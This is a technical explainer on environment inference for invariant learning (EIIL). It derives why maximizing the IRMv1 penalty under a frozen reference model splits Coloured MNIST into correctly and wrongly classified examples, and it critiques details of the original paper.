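# Inferring training environments by maximizing an invariance penalty under a fixed reference model

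## Spurious features, environments and the invariance penalty

Environment inference is a machine learning technique for training classifiers that stay accurate when conditions change. Some patterns in any set of labelled examples hold only in that set. Invariant learning methods are meant to make a classifier ignore such patterns by comparing data from different conditions, but they need a record of which condition each example came from. Environment inference does not need this record. It takes an already trained classifier, computes the split of the training data into two parts on which this classifier most violates an invariance rule, and passes the parts to an ordinary invariant learning method. The best-known version is EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021).

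*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the usual illustration of the problem, which is classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by using the background, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label can change or reverse elsewhere. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label stays the same in every setting.

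### Coloured MNIST

With photographs, nobody knows exactly how reliable each feature is. Arjovsky and colleagues built an artificial task in which the designer sets the reliabilities. It begins with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and changes it as follows:

1. Digits 0 to 4 receive the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. With probability 0.25 the preliminary label flips. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
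3. Each image receives a colour code equal to its final label, except that the code flips with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Code 1 means red and code 0 means green.

| How often the feature matches the final label | Training 1 | Training 2 | Both pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
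| Shape (invariant) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour follows the final label, including its noise, while shape only indicates the label before the noise was added. Colour is therefore the more reliable predictor in training.

Ordinary training takes no account of environments. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all the examples and minimizes the average loss,

$$C^{ERM}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\Phi(x), y)],$$

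where $\Phi$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its label and $\ell$ the loss on one example. On the pooled data colour is right 85% of the time, which makes odds of about 5.7 to 1, while shape gives odds of 3 to 1. Whenever the two disagree, the better bet is colour. So the most accurate classifier for the pooled data goes by colour every time, and shape never changes its answer.

The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test, close to the 85% and 10% that a classifier using only colour would score. Its test accuracy is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The extra two points in training probably come from memorized images, since no rule based on colour and shape can beat 85% there. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% in any environment, because the noise corrupts a quarter of the labels. A network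 given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test.

### The constraint and the penalty

An environment is a subset of the data within which the relation between spurious features and labels may differ from that in other subsets. The two training sets of Coloured MNIST are environments, and so might be the photographs from two countries or the scans from two hospitals. Invariant learning uses the differences between them. Creager and colleagues state its central requirement as the environment invariance constraint:

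$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2] \quad \text{for all } h, e_1, e_2.$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of the input, $h is one value that the representation can take, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are environments. The constraint requires the expected label of examples with the same representation to be the same in every environment. If the representation is just the colour, the constraint fails, because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. If the representation is the digit's class by shape, the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both environments, so the constraint holds.

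In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the 2019 paper, states the underlying principle informally: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." His formal version is $Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$, meaning that the label is independent of the environment given the representation. With two classes, this is equivalent to the constraint above, because the mean of a 0/1 variable determines its distribution.

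The constraint alone isn't enough to train on. A model that maps every image to the same value satisfies it whenever the classes have the same proportions everywhere, and such a model is useless. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore combines invariance with accuracy. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, and split the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it. The IRM problem is

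$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

The same classifier has to be the best in each environment. For the common losses, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the representation, which links the IRM problem to the constraint.

Solving it directly is hard, because every constraint contains a training problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version they name IRMv1:

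$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

Now $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. The second term is the IRMv1 penalty. For each environment it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the multiplier, that is, how fast the loss would change if one scaled all the outputs up or down a little. A gradient of zero in every environment means that no rescaling would help in any of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance against accuracy. (The main text of Creager and colleagues leaves out the square, which alters the scale of the penalty but not where it vanishes.)

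For example, a classifier on Coloured MNIST might read only colour and give probability 0.85 to the label that the colour suggests, which is the right confidence for the pooled data. Its output, in log-odds, is plus or minus $a = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. Under cross-entropy loss, in an environment where colour matches the label with frequency $p$, the derivative with respect to the multiplier is $a(0.85 - p)$. This is +0.087 in the first training environment, where the classifier is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident, so no single multiplier is optimal in both. The two derivatives cancel on the pooled data, so ERM does not push the classifier to change. A classifier that reads only shape, with confidence 0.75, has a derivative of zero in both environments.

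The signal is weak, though. The colour classifier's squared derivatives add up to about 0.015, while its summed loss is about 0.28 lower than the shape classifier's. $\lambda$ therefore has to exceed roughly 19 before the shape classifier has the lower objective value.

With a strong penalty, Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% test accuracy with IRM, compared with 17.1% for ERM. The gradient condition is easier to satisfy than the constraint it replaces, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on variants of Coloured MNIST.

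### GroupDRO and V-REx

Two other objectives use environment labels and recur in the literature on environment inference. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; (x,y))],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds photographed against land. Their method assumes a known group for every training example, though not for test examples.

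V-REx, the variance form of risk extrapolation, adds a penalty on the spread of the losses across $m$ environments:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)).$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ERM, and a very large $\beta$ forces the losses to be equal. The colour classifier from the calculation above has losses of about 0.51 and 0.34 in the two training environments, and the shape classifier has 0.56 in both, so a large enough $\beta$ favours shape. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They concede that if the labels in one environment are inherently noisier, equal losses are the wrong target and IRM does better.

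Their comparison on Coloured MNIST shows how much GroupDRO depends on its groups. V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, while GroupDRO, which the paper also calls risk interpolation, reached only 22.3% with the two training environments as its groups. GroupDRO optimizes performance in the worst environment, but even where colour is less reliable, it is right 80% of the time, more often than shape, so the model still relies on colour. Avoiding this requires a group in which colour fails to predict the label, which neither training environment provides.

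The good results for IRM and V-REx also depend on how one chooses hyperparameters such as $\lambda$. When Krueger and colleagues used the DomainBed benchmark suite and chose them on held-out training data, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on its Coloured MNIST task, within 0.3 points of each other. Lopez-Paz now calls the evidence for IRM over ERM limited. Any benefit from environment inference therefore depends on second-stage methods that are fragile.

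### Missing environment labels

All of these objectives require each example to be labeled with its environment, and most datasets don't include these labels. Sometimes people remove the information when they build the dataset. For example, the MNIST digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of the dataset shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be similar. In other cases, privacy rules make the information unavailable. Even when there is plenty of side information, such as the device, hospital and department for a medical image, Creager and colleagues point out that it is unclear which of these should define the environments.

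A careless choice of environments can be worse than none. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting on an arbitrary variable does produce differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance being sought. Lopez-Paz cites the philosopher of science Federica Russo, who concluded from work on testing causal claims in the social sciences that there is no "golden recipe" for selecting environments.

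EIIL computes the environments instead, in two stages. The environment inference stage freezes a reference model, usually a network trained by ERM, and assigns each training example to one of two environments so that the frozen model violates the invariance requirement as much as possible. The second stage discards the reference model and trains a new one, the invariant learner, from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or GroupDRO as the objective. This approach makes use of the reference model's bias. If the model relies on colour, the split that maximizes the violation should be one across which the relationship between colour and label changes, and training on that split should discourage the invariant learner from relying on colour.

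### Where the method came from

The EIIL paper appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Its search for a worst-case split comes from research on algorithmic fairness, which had also faced the problem of missing labels. A lender or a court may want a score that works equally well for every demographic group, while law or ethics prevents it from recording who belongs to which group. Several fairness methods therefore search the data for the group on which the model performs worst.

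Creager and colleagues name three such methods as inspirations. Multicalibration (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2018) requires a classifier's predicted probabilities to be right on average within every group that a given class of simple rules can pick out, including groups that overlap. The original algorithm had to enumerate the groups. Multiaccuracy (Kim and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the requirement from calibration to accuracy. It corrects a trained classifier over several rounds, in each of which an auxiliary model finds a group on which the classifier performs poorly. Adversarially reweighted learning (Lahoti and colleagues, 2020) trains a second model alongside the classifier to put more weight on examples with high loss. Unlike all three, EIIL outputs a fixed partition of the training data, which any learner that needs environment labels can use, and its purpose is to keep predictions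 accurate when the data change.

The invariance constraint itself has a twin in fairness research, known as group sufficiency. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define a score $f$ as sufficient with respect to a group attribute $A$ if $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X), A]$. Once one knows the score, group membership says nothing more about the expected outcome. Put "environment" for "group" and "representation" for "score", and this is the environment invariance constraint. They measure departures from it by the sufficiency gap,

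$$\mathbf{suf}_f(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X), A]\,\big|\,\big],$$

which compares each group with the pooled data. Creager and colleagues use a variant that compares two environments directly.

Liu and colleagues also prove that ordinary training tends to produce nearly sufficient scores without any special penalty, which seems to weaken the case for invariant learning. Their bound on the sufficiency gap grows with the square root of the model's excess loss over the best possible score that uses each person's group. It therefore guarantees a small gap only where knowing the group would improve the predictions very little. Environment inference uses the labels to form its environments, so knowing the environment can greatly improve predictions of the label, and in that case the bound does not guarantee a small gap.

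## How the inference step splits the data

The environment inference step assigns each training example to one of two environments so as to maximize the IRMv1 penalty of the frozen reference model. Creager and colleagues search for the maximum by gradient ascent. With two classes, there is also an exact solution, which places the examples the reference model classifies correctly in one environment and those it misclassifies in the other.

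### Algorithm 1

Suppose there are $N$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1. The procedure, which the paper lists as Algorithm 1, runs as follows:

1. Freeze the reference model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run every training example through it and store the output $f_i$. This is a logit (log-odds), positive if the model predicts label 1 and negative if it predicts label 0.
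3. Give each example a random number $q_i$ between 0 and 1. This is its soft assignment: a share $q_i$ of the example counts towards environment 1 and the remaining $1-q_i$ towards environment 2.
4. Write down the average loss in each environment, with the shares as weights and the dummy multiplier $w$ on the outputs.
5. Take the gradient of both losses with respect to $w$ at $w=1$, and add up the sizes of the two gradients.
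6. Adjust all the $q_i$ slightly so that this sum increases. Go back to step 4 and repeat a fixed number of times.
7. Toss a biased coin for each example, which sends it to environment 1 with probability $q_i$ and otherwise to environment 2.

The soft losses in step 4 are

$$\tilde R^1(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\,\ell(w f_i, y_i), \qquad \tilde R^2(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-q_i)\,\ell(w f_i, y_i),$$

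and the objective in step 5 is

$$C^{EI}(q) = \left|\frac{\partial \tilde R^1}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} + \left|\frac{\partial \tilde R^2}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}.$$

There are $2^N$ ways to sort $N$ examples into two environments, far too many to try. The inference step uses soft assignments, which are shares between 0 and 1, because the penalty can be differentiated with respect to them and so maximized by gradient ascent. This would not be possible with yes-or-no assignments.

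Full IRMv1 also includes the average loss of each environment. Creager and colleagues drop that term because they want the largest violation regardless of the loss. Keeping it would make no difference here, since the two soft losses always add up to the pooled loss, which doesn't depend on the assignments.

After step 2, the procedure uses only the stored outputs and the labels, so two images with the same output and label are interchangeable. This also keeps the problem small. Coloured MNIST has 50,000 training images and therefore 50,000 unknowns, compared with about 306,000 weights in the network.

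The code that Creager published with the paper differs slightly from the pseudocode. It writes each $q_i$ as $\sigma(u_i)$, where $u_i$ can be any real number and the sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. It draws the starting values of $u_i$ from a standard normal distribution. At the end, it assigns an example to environment 1 if $q_i$ is above 0.5 and to environment 2 otherwise, instead of choosing the environment at random.

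### Settings and cost

The paper gives settings for Coloured MNIST and for Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For both, it uses Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer that adapts the step size for each unknown.

| | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 4,795 |
| Training of the reference model | 1,000 steps | 1 epoch (one pass through the data) |
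| Steps to infer the environments | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Adam learning rate for the inference | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Invariant learner | IRM | GroupDRO |
| Time for the invariant learner alone | 2.20 minutes (10 runs) | 4.716 hours |
| Time for all of EIIL | 6.6 minutes (10 runs) | 4.737 hours |

These times are for one NVIDIA Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card from 2016. On Coloured MNIST EIIL takes three times as long as IRM alone. Training the ten reference models accounts for about 2.2 of the extra minutes, and inferring the environments for roughly another 2.2, or 13 seconds per run. On Waterbirds the reference model and the inference together add about 75 seconds to a job of nearly five hours, an increase of 0.4%. Each inference step is cheap because it works with one stored number per example, and its cost does not grow with the size of the network. (The published script for Coloured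 MNIST trains the reference model for 501 steps, not 1,000.)

### The split that maximizes the penalty

Creager and colleagues claim that sorting the examples by class maximizes the soft penalty. This is mistaken, for a reason explained under the binning heuristic below. The short derivation that follows, which is not in their paper, leads to a different split.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the multiplier is

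$$g_i = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w f_i, y_i)\right|_{w=1} = (\sigma(f_i) - y_i)\, f_i.$$

When the label is 1 and the model predicts 1, $f_i$ is positive and $\sigma(f_i) - 1$ is negative, so $g_i$ is negative. If the model predicts 0 instead, both factors are negative and $g_i$ is positive. For label 0, both factors have the opposite signs, so $g_i$ is again negative for correct predictions and positive for errors. This is because scaling up the output makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss where it is right and raises the loss where it is wrong.

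The objective is then

$$C^{EI}(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_i q_i g_i\right| + \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_i (1-q_i) g_i\right| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |g_i|.$$

The inequality is the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The shares $q_i$ and $1-q_i$ add up to 1, so they disappear from the bound. The two sides are equal only if nothing cancels within either environment, so one environment must hold all the positive $g_i$ and the other all the negative ones, which is the error split. If the reference model gets some examples right and some wrong, this split is the only maximum, apart from swapping the names of the two environments and choosing where to put examples with $g_i = 0$.

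The colour classifier on Coloured MNIST, with its calibrated confidence of 0.85, has a logit of plus or minus 1.73, so $g_i$ is −0.26 for the 85% of images it gets right and +1.47 for the 15% it gets wrong. The error split gives an objective of $0.85 \times 0.26 + 0.15 \times 1.47 \approx 0.44$. The two environments that come with the dataset give 0.087, about a fifth as much. This classifier is wrong when an image's colour disagrees with its label, so the error split is also the agreement split, which Creager and colleagues single out in Proposition 1 for a model that uses only the spurious feature.

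Comparing each prediction with its label is therefore enough to find the best split, without thousands of optimization steps. The reference model's confidence also has no effect on the best split, so two reference models that make the same mistakes lead to the same environments, even if one predicts with near certainty and the other with very low confidence.

The reference model's confidence affects how closely the gradient search approaches that optimum. On Coloured MNIST, Adam moves each $u_i$ by at most roughly 0.001 per step, or about 10 over 10,000 steps. Nearly all the starting values lie between −4 and 4, so this is enough to move an example to the correct side. But for a correct prediction with a logit of 10, $g_i$ is only −0.00045, and dividing by 50,000 makes it tiny. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$,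 and here the constant is larger than the estimate. The example then moves at about a tenth of the normal speed and may still be on its randomly chosen side when the search stops. A very confident reference model may therefore produce an error split with some noise among the examples it classifies correctly with the most confidence.

### Squared and unsquared gradients

The pseudocode adds the sizes of the two gradients without squaring them. Creager also writes the IRMv1 penalty without a square in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023). The published code instead squares the two gradients and averages the results.

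This does not change the optimum. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the derivatives of the two soft losses. Their sum is $S$, the derivative of the pooled loss, which does not depend on the assignments. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive $g_i$ divided by $N$, and let $M$ be the absolute value of the sum of the negative $g_i$ divided by $N$. Depending on the assignments, $S_1$ can take any value from $-M$ to $P$, and $S_2$ equals $P - M - S_1$. As a function of $S_1$, $S_1^2 + S_2^2$ is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is largest at the ends of that range. Both ends correspond to the error split and give $P^2 + M^2$.

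Squaring does change how the search gets there, and here the code is better than the pseudocode. The two derivatives with respect to one assignment are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q_i}\big(|S_1| + |S_2|\big) = \frac{g_i}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{sign}\,S_1 - \mathrm{sign}\,S_2\big), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial q_i}\big(S_1^2 + S_2^2\big) = \frac{2 g_i}{N}\,(S_1 - S_2).$$

If $S_1$ and $S_2$ have the same sign, the expression on the left is zero for every example, and the search cannot start. This is likely because random starting values put both $S_1$ and $S_2$ close to $S/2$. For a colour classifier on 50,000 images, the random difference between them is on the order of 0.001. A classifier that predicts a probability of 0.853 when the correct value is 0.85 has $S \approx 0.005$, so both would almost certainly start positive. The literal pseudocode would then return a random split. The squared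 version has a nonzero slope wherever $S_1$ and $S_2$ differ, and the initial difference grows during the search.

A reference model trained to convergence by ERM should have $S$ near zero, since otherwise rescaling its outputs would reduce its training loss. $S$ need not be near zero for a model trained for only one pass over the data, as on Waterbirds. Anyone reimplementing EIIL from the paper should therefore square the gradients.

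### More than two classes

With several classes, the reference model outputs one logit $f_{i,c}$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities $p_{i,c}$. If a single multiplier scales all of them, the derivative for one example becomes

$$g_i = \sum_c p_{i,c}\, f_{i,c} - f_{i,y_i},$$

the softmax-weighted mean of the logits minus the logit of the true class. The triangle inequality applies as before, so the best split still separates positive $g_i$ from negative ones.

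With more than two classes, this split does not exactly separate correct predictions from errors. If the prediction is correct, the true class has the highest logit, which cannot be below a weighted mean of the logits, so $g_i$ is never positive. If the prediction is wrong, $g_i$ can have either sign. For example, if the logits are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the second class is the true one, the weighted mean is about 0.80. Then $g_i$ is about −0.10, and the error goes into the same environment as the correct predictions. Only errors in which the true class's logit is below the weighted mean go into the other environment. With two classes, this includes every error, because the true class of a misclassified example always has the lower logit.

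Creager and colleagues describe IRMv1 with a separate multiplier for each output. The derivative for one example is then a vector whose entry for class $c$ is $(p_{i,c} - \mathbb{1}[y_i = c])\, f_{i,c}$. These vectors point in many directions, so some cancellation is usually unavoidable and no split reaches the upper bound. The best split divides the vectors by a hyperplane through the origin, whose position depends on the whole dataset, so no rule can assign each example on its own.

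In regression with squared error and one multiplier, $g_i = 2(f_i - y_i) f_i$. Its sign separates predictions that should be scaled down from those that should be scaled up, so one environment contains the overshooting predictions and the other contains the undershooting ones. In every version with a single multiplier, an example's environment depends on whether scaling up the model's output would raise or lower the loss on that example.

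### Dividing by the size of the environment

The soft losses divide by $N$, the size of the whole training set. Ordinary IRM divides each environment's loss by the number of examples in that environment, as do Creager and colleagues when they analyse the soft penalty in their appendix. The derivation above depends on this difference.

When each environment's term is divided by that environment's own size, the objective is the sum of the absolute values of the two environments' average derivatives. The error split is still the best choice for the calibrated colour classifier. It gives $1.47 + 0.26 = 1.73$, and no split can do better because $g_i$ has one value for all the errors and another for all the correct predictions.

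A real network is more confident about some of its errors than about others. If one error has a logit of 4 on the wrong side and the other values stay the same, its $g_i$ is about 3.93. Putting this image alone in environment 1 and everything else in environment 2 gives averages of 3.93 and almost exactly zero, which beats the error split's 1.73 by a wide margin. Maximizing the penalty can therefore produce an environment with only a handful of very confident mistakes, too few for an invariant learner to learn anything from.

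Errors affect the split more than correct predictions do. For a correct prediction, the size of $g_i$ never exceeds 0.28, because the loss flattens out as the model becomes more confident. For an error, it grows roughly in proportion to the logit. Dividing by $N$ instead means that a single image contributes almost nothing and that adding another error to the environment of errors always increases the objective. The pseudocode and the published code both divide by $N$, so the practical method avoids this problem.

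### The binning heuristic

Creager and colleagues also propose a shortcut that works with the environment invariance constraint itself. The constraint concerns the expected label among examples with the same representation. For a network whose output is a continuous number, hardly any two examples share exactly the same value, so there is nothing to average. The shortcut sorts the examples into bins of similar output and treats all the examples in a bin as if they had the same representation. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, it measures the violation by

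$$\Delta_{EIC} \approx \sum_b \Big( \sum_i s_{ib}\, y_i\, q_i - \sum_i s_{ib}\, y_i\,(1-q_i) \Big)^2,$$

where $s_{ib}$ is 1 if example $i$ lies in bin $b$ and 0 otherwise. To maximize this, one puts all the examples with label $+1$ in one environment and all those with label $-1$ in the other. Each bin that holds $n_b$ examples then contributes $n_b^2$, the highest value possible.

The paper notes in passing that this solution isn't unique. The formula squares the difference for each bin separately, so either environment can receive the positive labels in any given bin. With $B$ bins, this gives $2^{B-1}$ different splits that all reach the maximum, or 512 for ten bins.

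Two of these splits matter most. The first puts the positive examples from every bin in environment 1, which separates the data by class. The second, the error split, gives environment 1 the positive examples from bins where the model predicts $+1$ and the negative examples from bins where it predicts $-1$, so environment 1 contains all the correct predictions.

The calibrated colour classifier has two bins, red and green. In the split by class, environment 1 contains every image with label 1, and environment 2 every image with label 0. For both colours, the expected label is therefore 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. This is the largest possible gap, so the split violates the constraint maximally.

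The classifier's IRMv1 penalty is still zero. Of the images with label 1, 85% are red, and the classifier gets them right, with $g_i = -0.26$. The other 15% are green, and it gets them wrong, with $g_i = +1.47$. The average is $0.85 \times (-0.26) + 0.15 \times 1.47 = 0$, and by symmetry it is also zero for label 0. Within each class, the classifier's accuracy equals its confidence, so rescaling its output would not reduce the loss in either environment.

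| Split of Coloured MNIST | Gap in the expected label, given colour | Objective of Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves | 0 | 0 |
| By class | 1 | 0 |
| By error | 1 | 0.44 |

This contradicts part of what Creager and colleagues claim. In an appendix, they argue that the split by class maximizes both the soft IRMv1 penalty and the violation of the constraint, and they conclude that a split that is optimal for the penalty is also optimal for the constraint. Their argument starts from the correct expression, which sums the derivatives of all the examples in an environment and then squares the total. The next line moves the sum over bins outside the square, which is invalid because derivatives from different bins can cancel. They do cancel in the split by class, where the red images lower the derivative of environment 1 and the green images raise it by the same amount.

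The conclusion still holds for the penalty that Algorithm 1 uses, at least with two classes. The error split maximizes that penalty. If no bin mixes the two predictions, the split also separates the labels perfectly within every bin, so it violates the constraint maximally. The reverse does not hold, because many splits violate the constraint maximally and some of them have no IRMv1 penalty.

The difference matters for the second stage. In the split by class, the expected label is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other for any representation. Shape and colour therefore both violate the constraint equally, and an invariant learner has no information about which to ignore. Maximizing the violation of the constraint is thus not enough to produce useful environments. Maximizing the IRMv1 penalty gives a better split because the penalty depends on whether the reference model was right. The exception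 is a reference model that gives every example the same output, for which the split by class and the error split are identical.

On Coloured MNIST, the reference model was so confident that only two bins contained any examples, and Creager and colleagues report that the heuristic then amounted to the error split, separating errors from correct predictions. Read literally, their rule of sending one label to each environment would have separated the classes, so the implementation must have reversed the assignment in one of the two bins. The paper doesn't explain how the assignment is chosen for each bin. An invariant learner trained on the binned environments reached 69.0% test accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the gradient search. This difference is well within the variation between runs, as one would expect if both methods find nearly the same split.

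"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" reports the same pattern on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with 269,038 training examples. The gradient search converges slowly on a dataset of this size. Binning consistently separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, so the paper skips the bins and splits by error directly. The gradient search did no better than this split. Splitting by error is also the first stage of Just Train Twice, which another group published at the same time.

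## Why the split is right when the reference model relies on the spurious feature

When the reference model predicts from the spurious feature alone, the error split, which maximizes the penalty, is the same as the agreement split. Creager and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that this split also violates the environment invariance constraint as strongly as any split can. On Coloured MNIST, it puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other.

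### Proposition 1

Let $y$ be the label, $z$ the spurious feature and $v$ the invariant feature, each equal to 0 or 1. The proposition has two parts:

- For fixed environments, if $y$ agrees with $z$ more often in one than in the other, a model that uses only $z$ violates the constraint maximally.
- For a fixed model that uses only $z$, the constraint is maximally violated by the environments $e_1 = \{y = z\}$ and $e_2 = \{y \neq z\}$.

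EIIL depends on the second part, because it freezes the model and then looks for environments. The proof measures the violation by a two-environment version of the sufficiency gap. For a model with score $S(x)$, the gap is

$$\Delta(S, e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_2]\,\big|\,\Big].$$

The gap between the two environments is the absolute difference in expected label at each value of the score, averaged over the data. It cannot exceed 1, because both expected labels lie between 0 and 1.

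Now let $S(x) = z$ and split the data by whether the label agrees with $z$. In $e_1$ the label equals $z$, so the expected label is 1 when $z = 1$ and 0 when $z = 0$. In $e_2$ the label is the opposite of $z$, so these values are reversed. The expected labels in the two environments differ by 1 for either value of $z$, so the gap reaches its maximum of 1.

The agreement split and the split by class both reach the maximum gap of 1, and only the penalty distinguishes them.

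The proposition allows any two environments in which $y$ and $z$ agree at different rates, but the proof of its first part covers only environments defined by agreement. In those environments, a representation that contains both $v$ and $z$ also has a gap of 1, because $z$ alone determines the label. Neither point affects EIIL, which needs only the second part.

### The supplied environments compared with the agreement split

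In the two training environments that come with Coloured MNIST, a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9, and a green image has label 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.1. The sufficiency gap of a colour-only classifier is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8 - 0.9| + |0.2 - 0.1|\big) = 0.1.$$

For the agreement split, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1 - 0| + |0 - 1|\big) = 1.$$

(The appendix of the EIIL paper prints a minus sign between the two terms of the first sum. That would make the gap zero, and the result of 0.1 given there requires a plus.)

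The supplied environments provide only a tenth of the possible contrast because colour predicts the label well in both. The agreement split puts the 15% of images with misleading colours in their own environment, whereas the supplied environments mix them with the rest.

Creager and colleagues do not calculate the IRMv1 penalties for the two splits, but the dataset's design determines them. For the calibrated colour classifier, each environment's penalty is the square of the derivative $a(0.85 - p)$ calculated earlier, where $a \approx 1.73$ and $p$ is how often colour matches the label in that environment.

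| | Supplied 1 | Supplied 2 | Inferred 1 (colour right) | Inferred 2 (colour wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training images | 50% | 50% | 85% | 15% |
| Colour matches the label | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Penalty of the colour classifier | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.07 | 2.17 |
| Penalty of the shape classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The colour classifier's total penalty is about 0.015 in the supplied environments and 2.24 in the inferred ones, roughly 150 times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the second inferred environment, where the classifier is 85% confident and always wrong. (Unlike the objective of Algorithm 1, these figures divide each environment's loss by that environment's own size.)

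### Why the invariant learner should choose shape

In the inferred environments, colour violates the constraint as much as possible and shape satisfies it. A representation that contains both features also violates it. Two other representations built from these features satisfy it: a constant, and whether shape and colour agree. Neither helps to predict the label, so shape is the only useful choice.

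The split also changes how much each image counts. IRM adds up the average losses of the environments, so the 15% of images in the second environment count as much in total as the other 85%, and each has about 5.7 times the weight of an image in the first. In the pooled data, colour matches the label about 5.7 times as often as it doesn't, so the weighting exactly cancels colour's advantage. In the weighted data, colour matches the label half the time and adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides.

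The calibrated shape classifier then has the lowest summed loss of any classifier based on these two features, about 1.12 compared with 2.06 for the colour classifier. Its penalty is also zero, so it minimizes the IRM objective for every $\lambda$, including zero. In the supplied environments, shape beat colour only when $\lambda$ exceeded roughly 19. In this idealized case, the right split makes the invariance penalty unnecessary, because weighting the two environments equally is enough. The penalty may still help with a real network, since the reference model's errors don't match the misleading colours exactly and the network can memorize images from the smaller environment.

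### The assumption about shape and colour

All of this assumes that shape and colour are independent given the label, written $v \perp z \mid y$. Among images with the same label, those with misleading colours must have misleading shapes just as often as the others do. Only then does shape match the label 75% of the time in both inferred environments. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because its designers chose the colour by looking at the final label and then flipping it at random, without regard to the digit. (The argument also needs the classes to have the same proportions in both environments, which holds here to a close approximation.)

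Creager and colleagues state a different condition in their appendix, $P(y \mid v, z) = P(y \mid v)$, meaning that colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known. This is false for Coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape does. It also doesn't follow from their causal chain, $v \to y \to z$, in which the invariant feature determines the label and the label determines the spurious feature. The chain implies $v \perp z \mid y$, which is the condition the argument requires.

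The two conditions can lead to opposite results. Suppose the designers had derived the colour from the preliminary label, before adding the label noise, and had then flipped the colour with probability 0.15. This dataset would satisfy the condition in the appendix. But whenever the noise flipped a label, shape would be wrong and colour usually would be too. After a split by agreement between colour and label, shape would match the label in 94% of the images in the first environment and 35% in the second. Shape would then violate the constraint, even though its relation to the label was stable in the original data. The agreement split is therefore safe only if any overlap between the two features' errors is due to chance. In photographs, poor light could break this condition by obscuring the animal and the background together.

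### Results on Coloured MNIST

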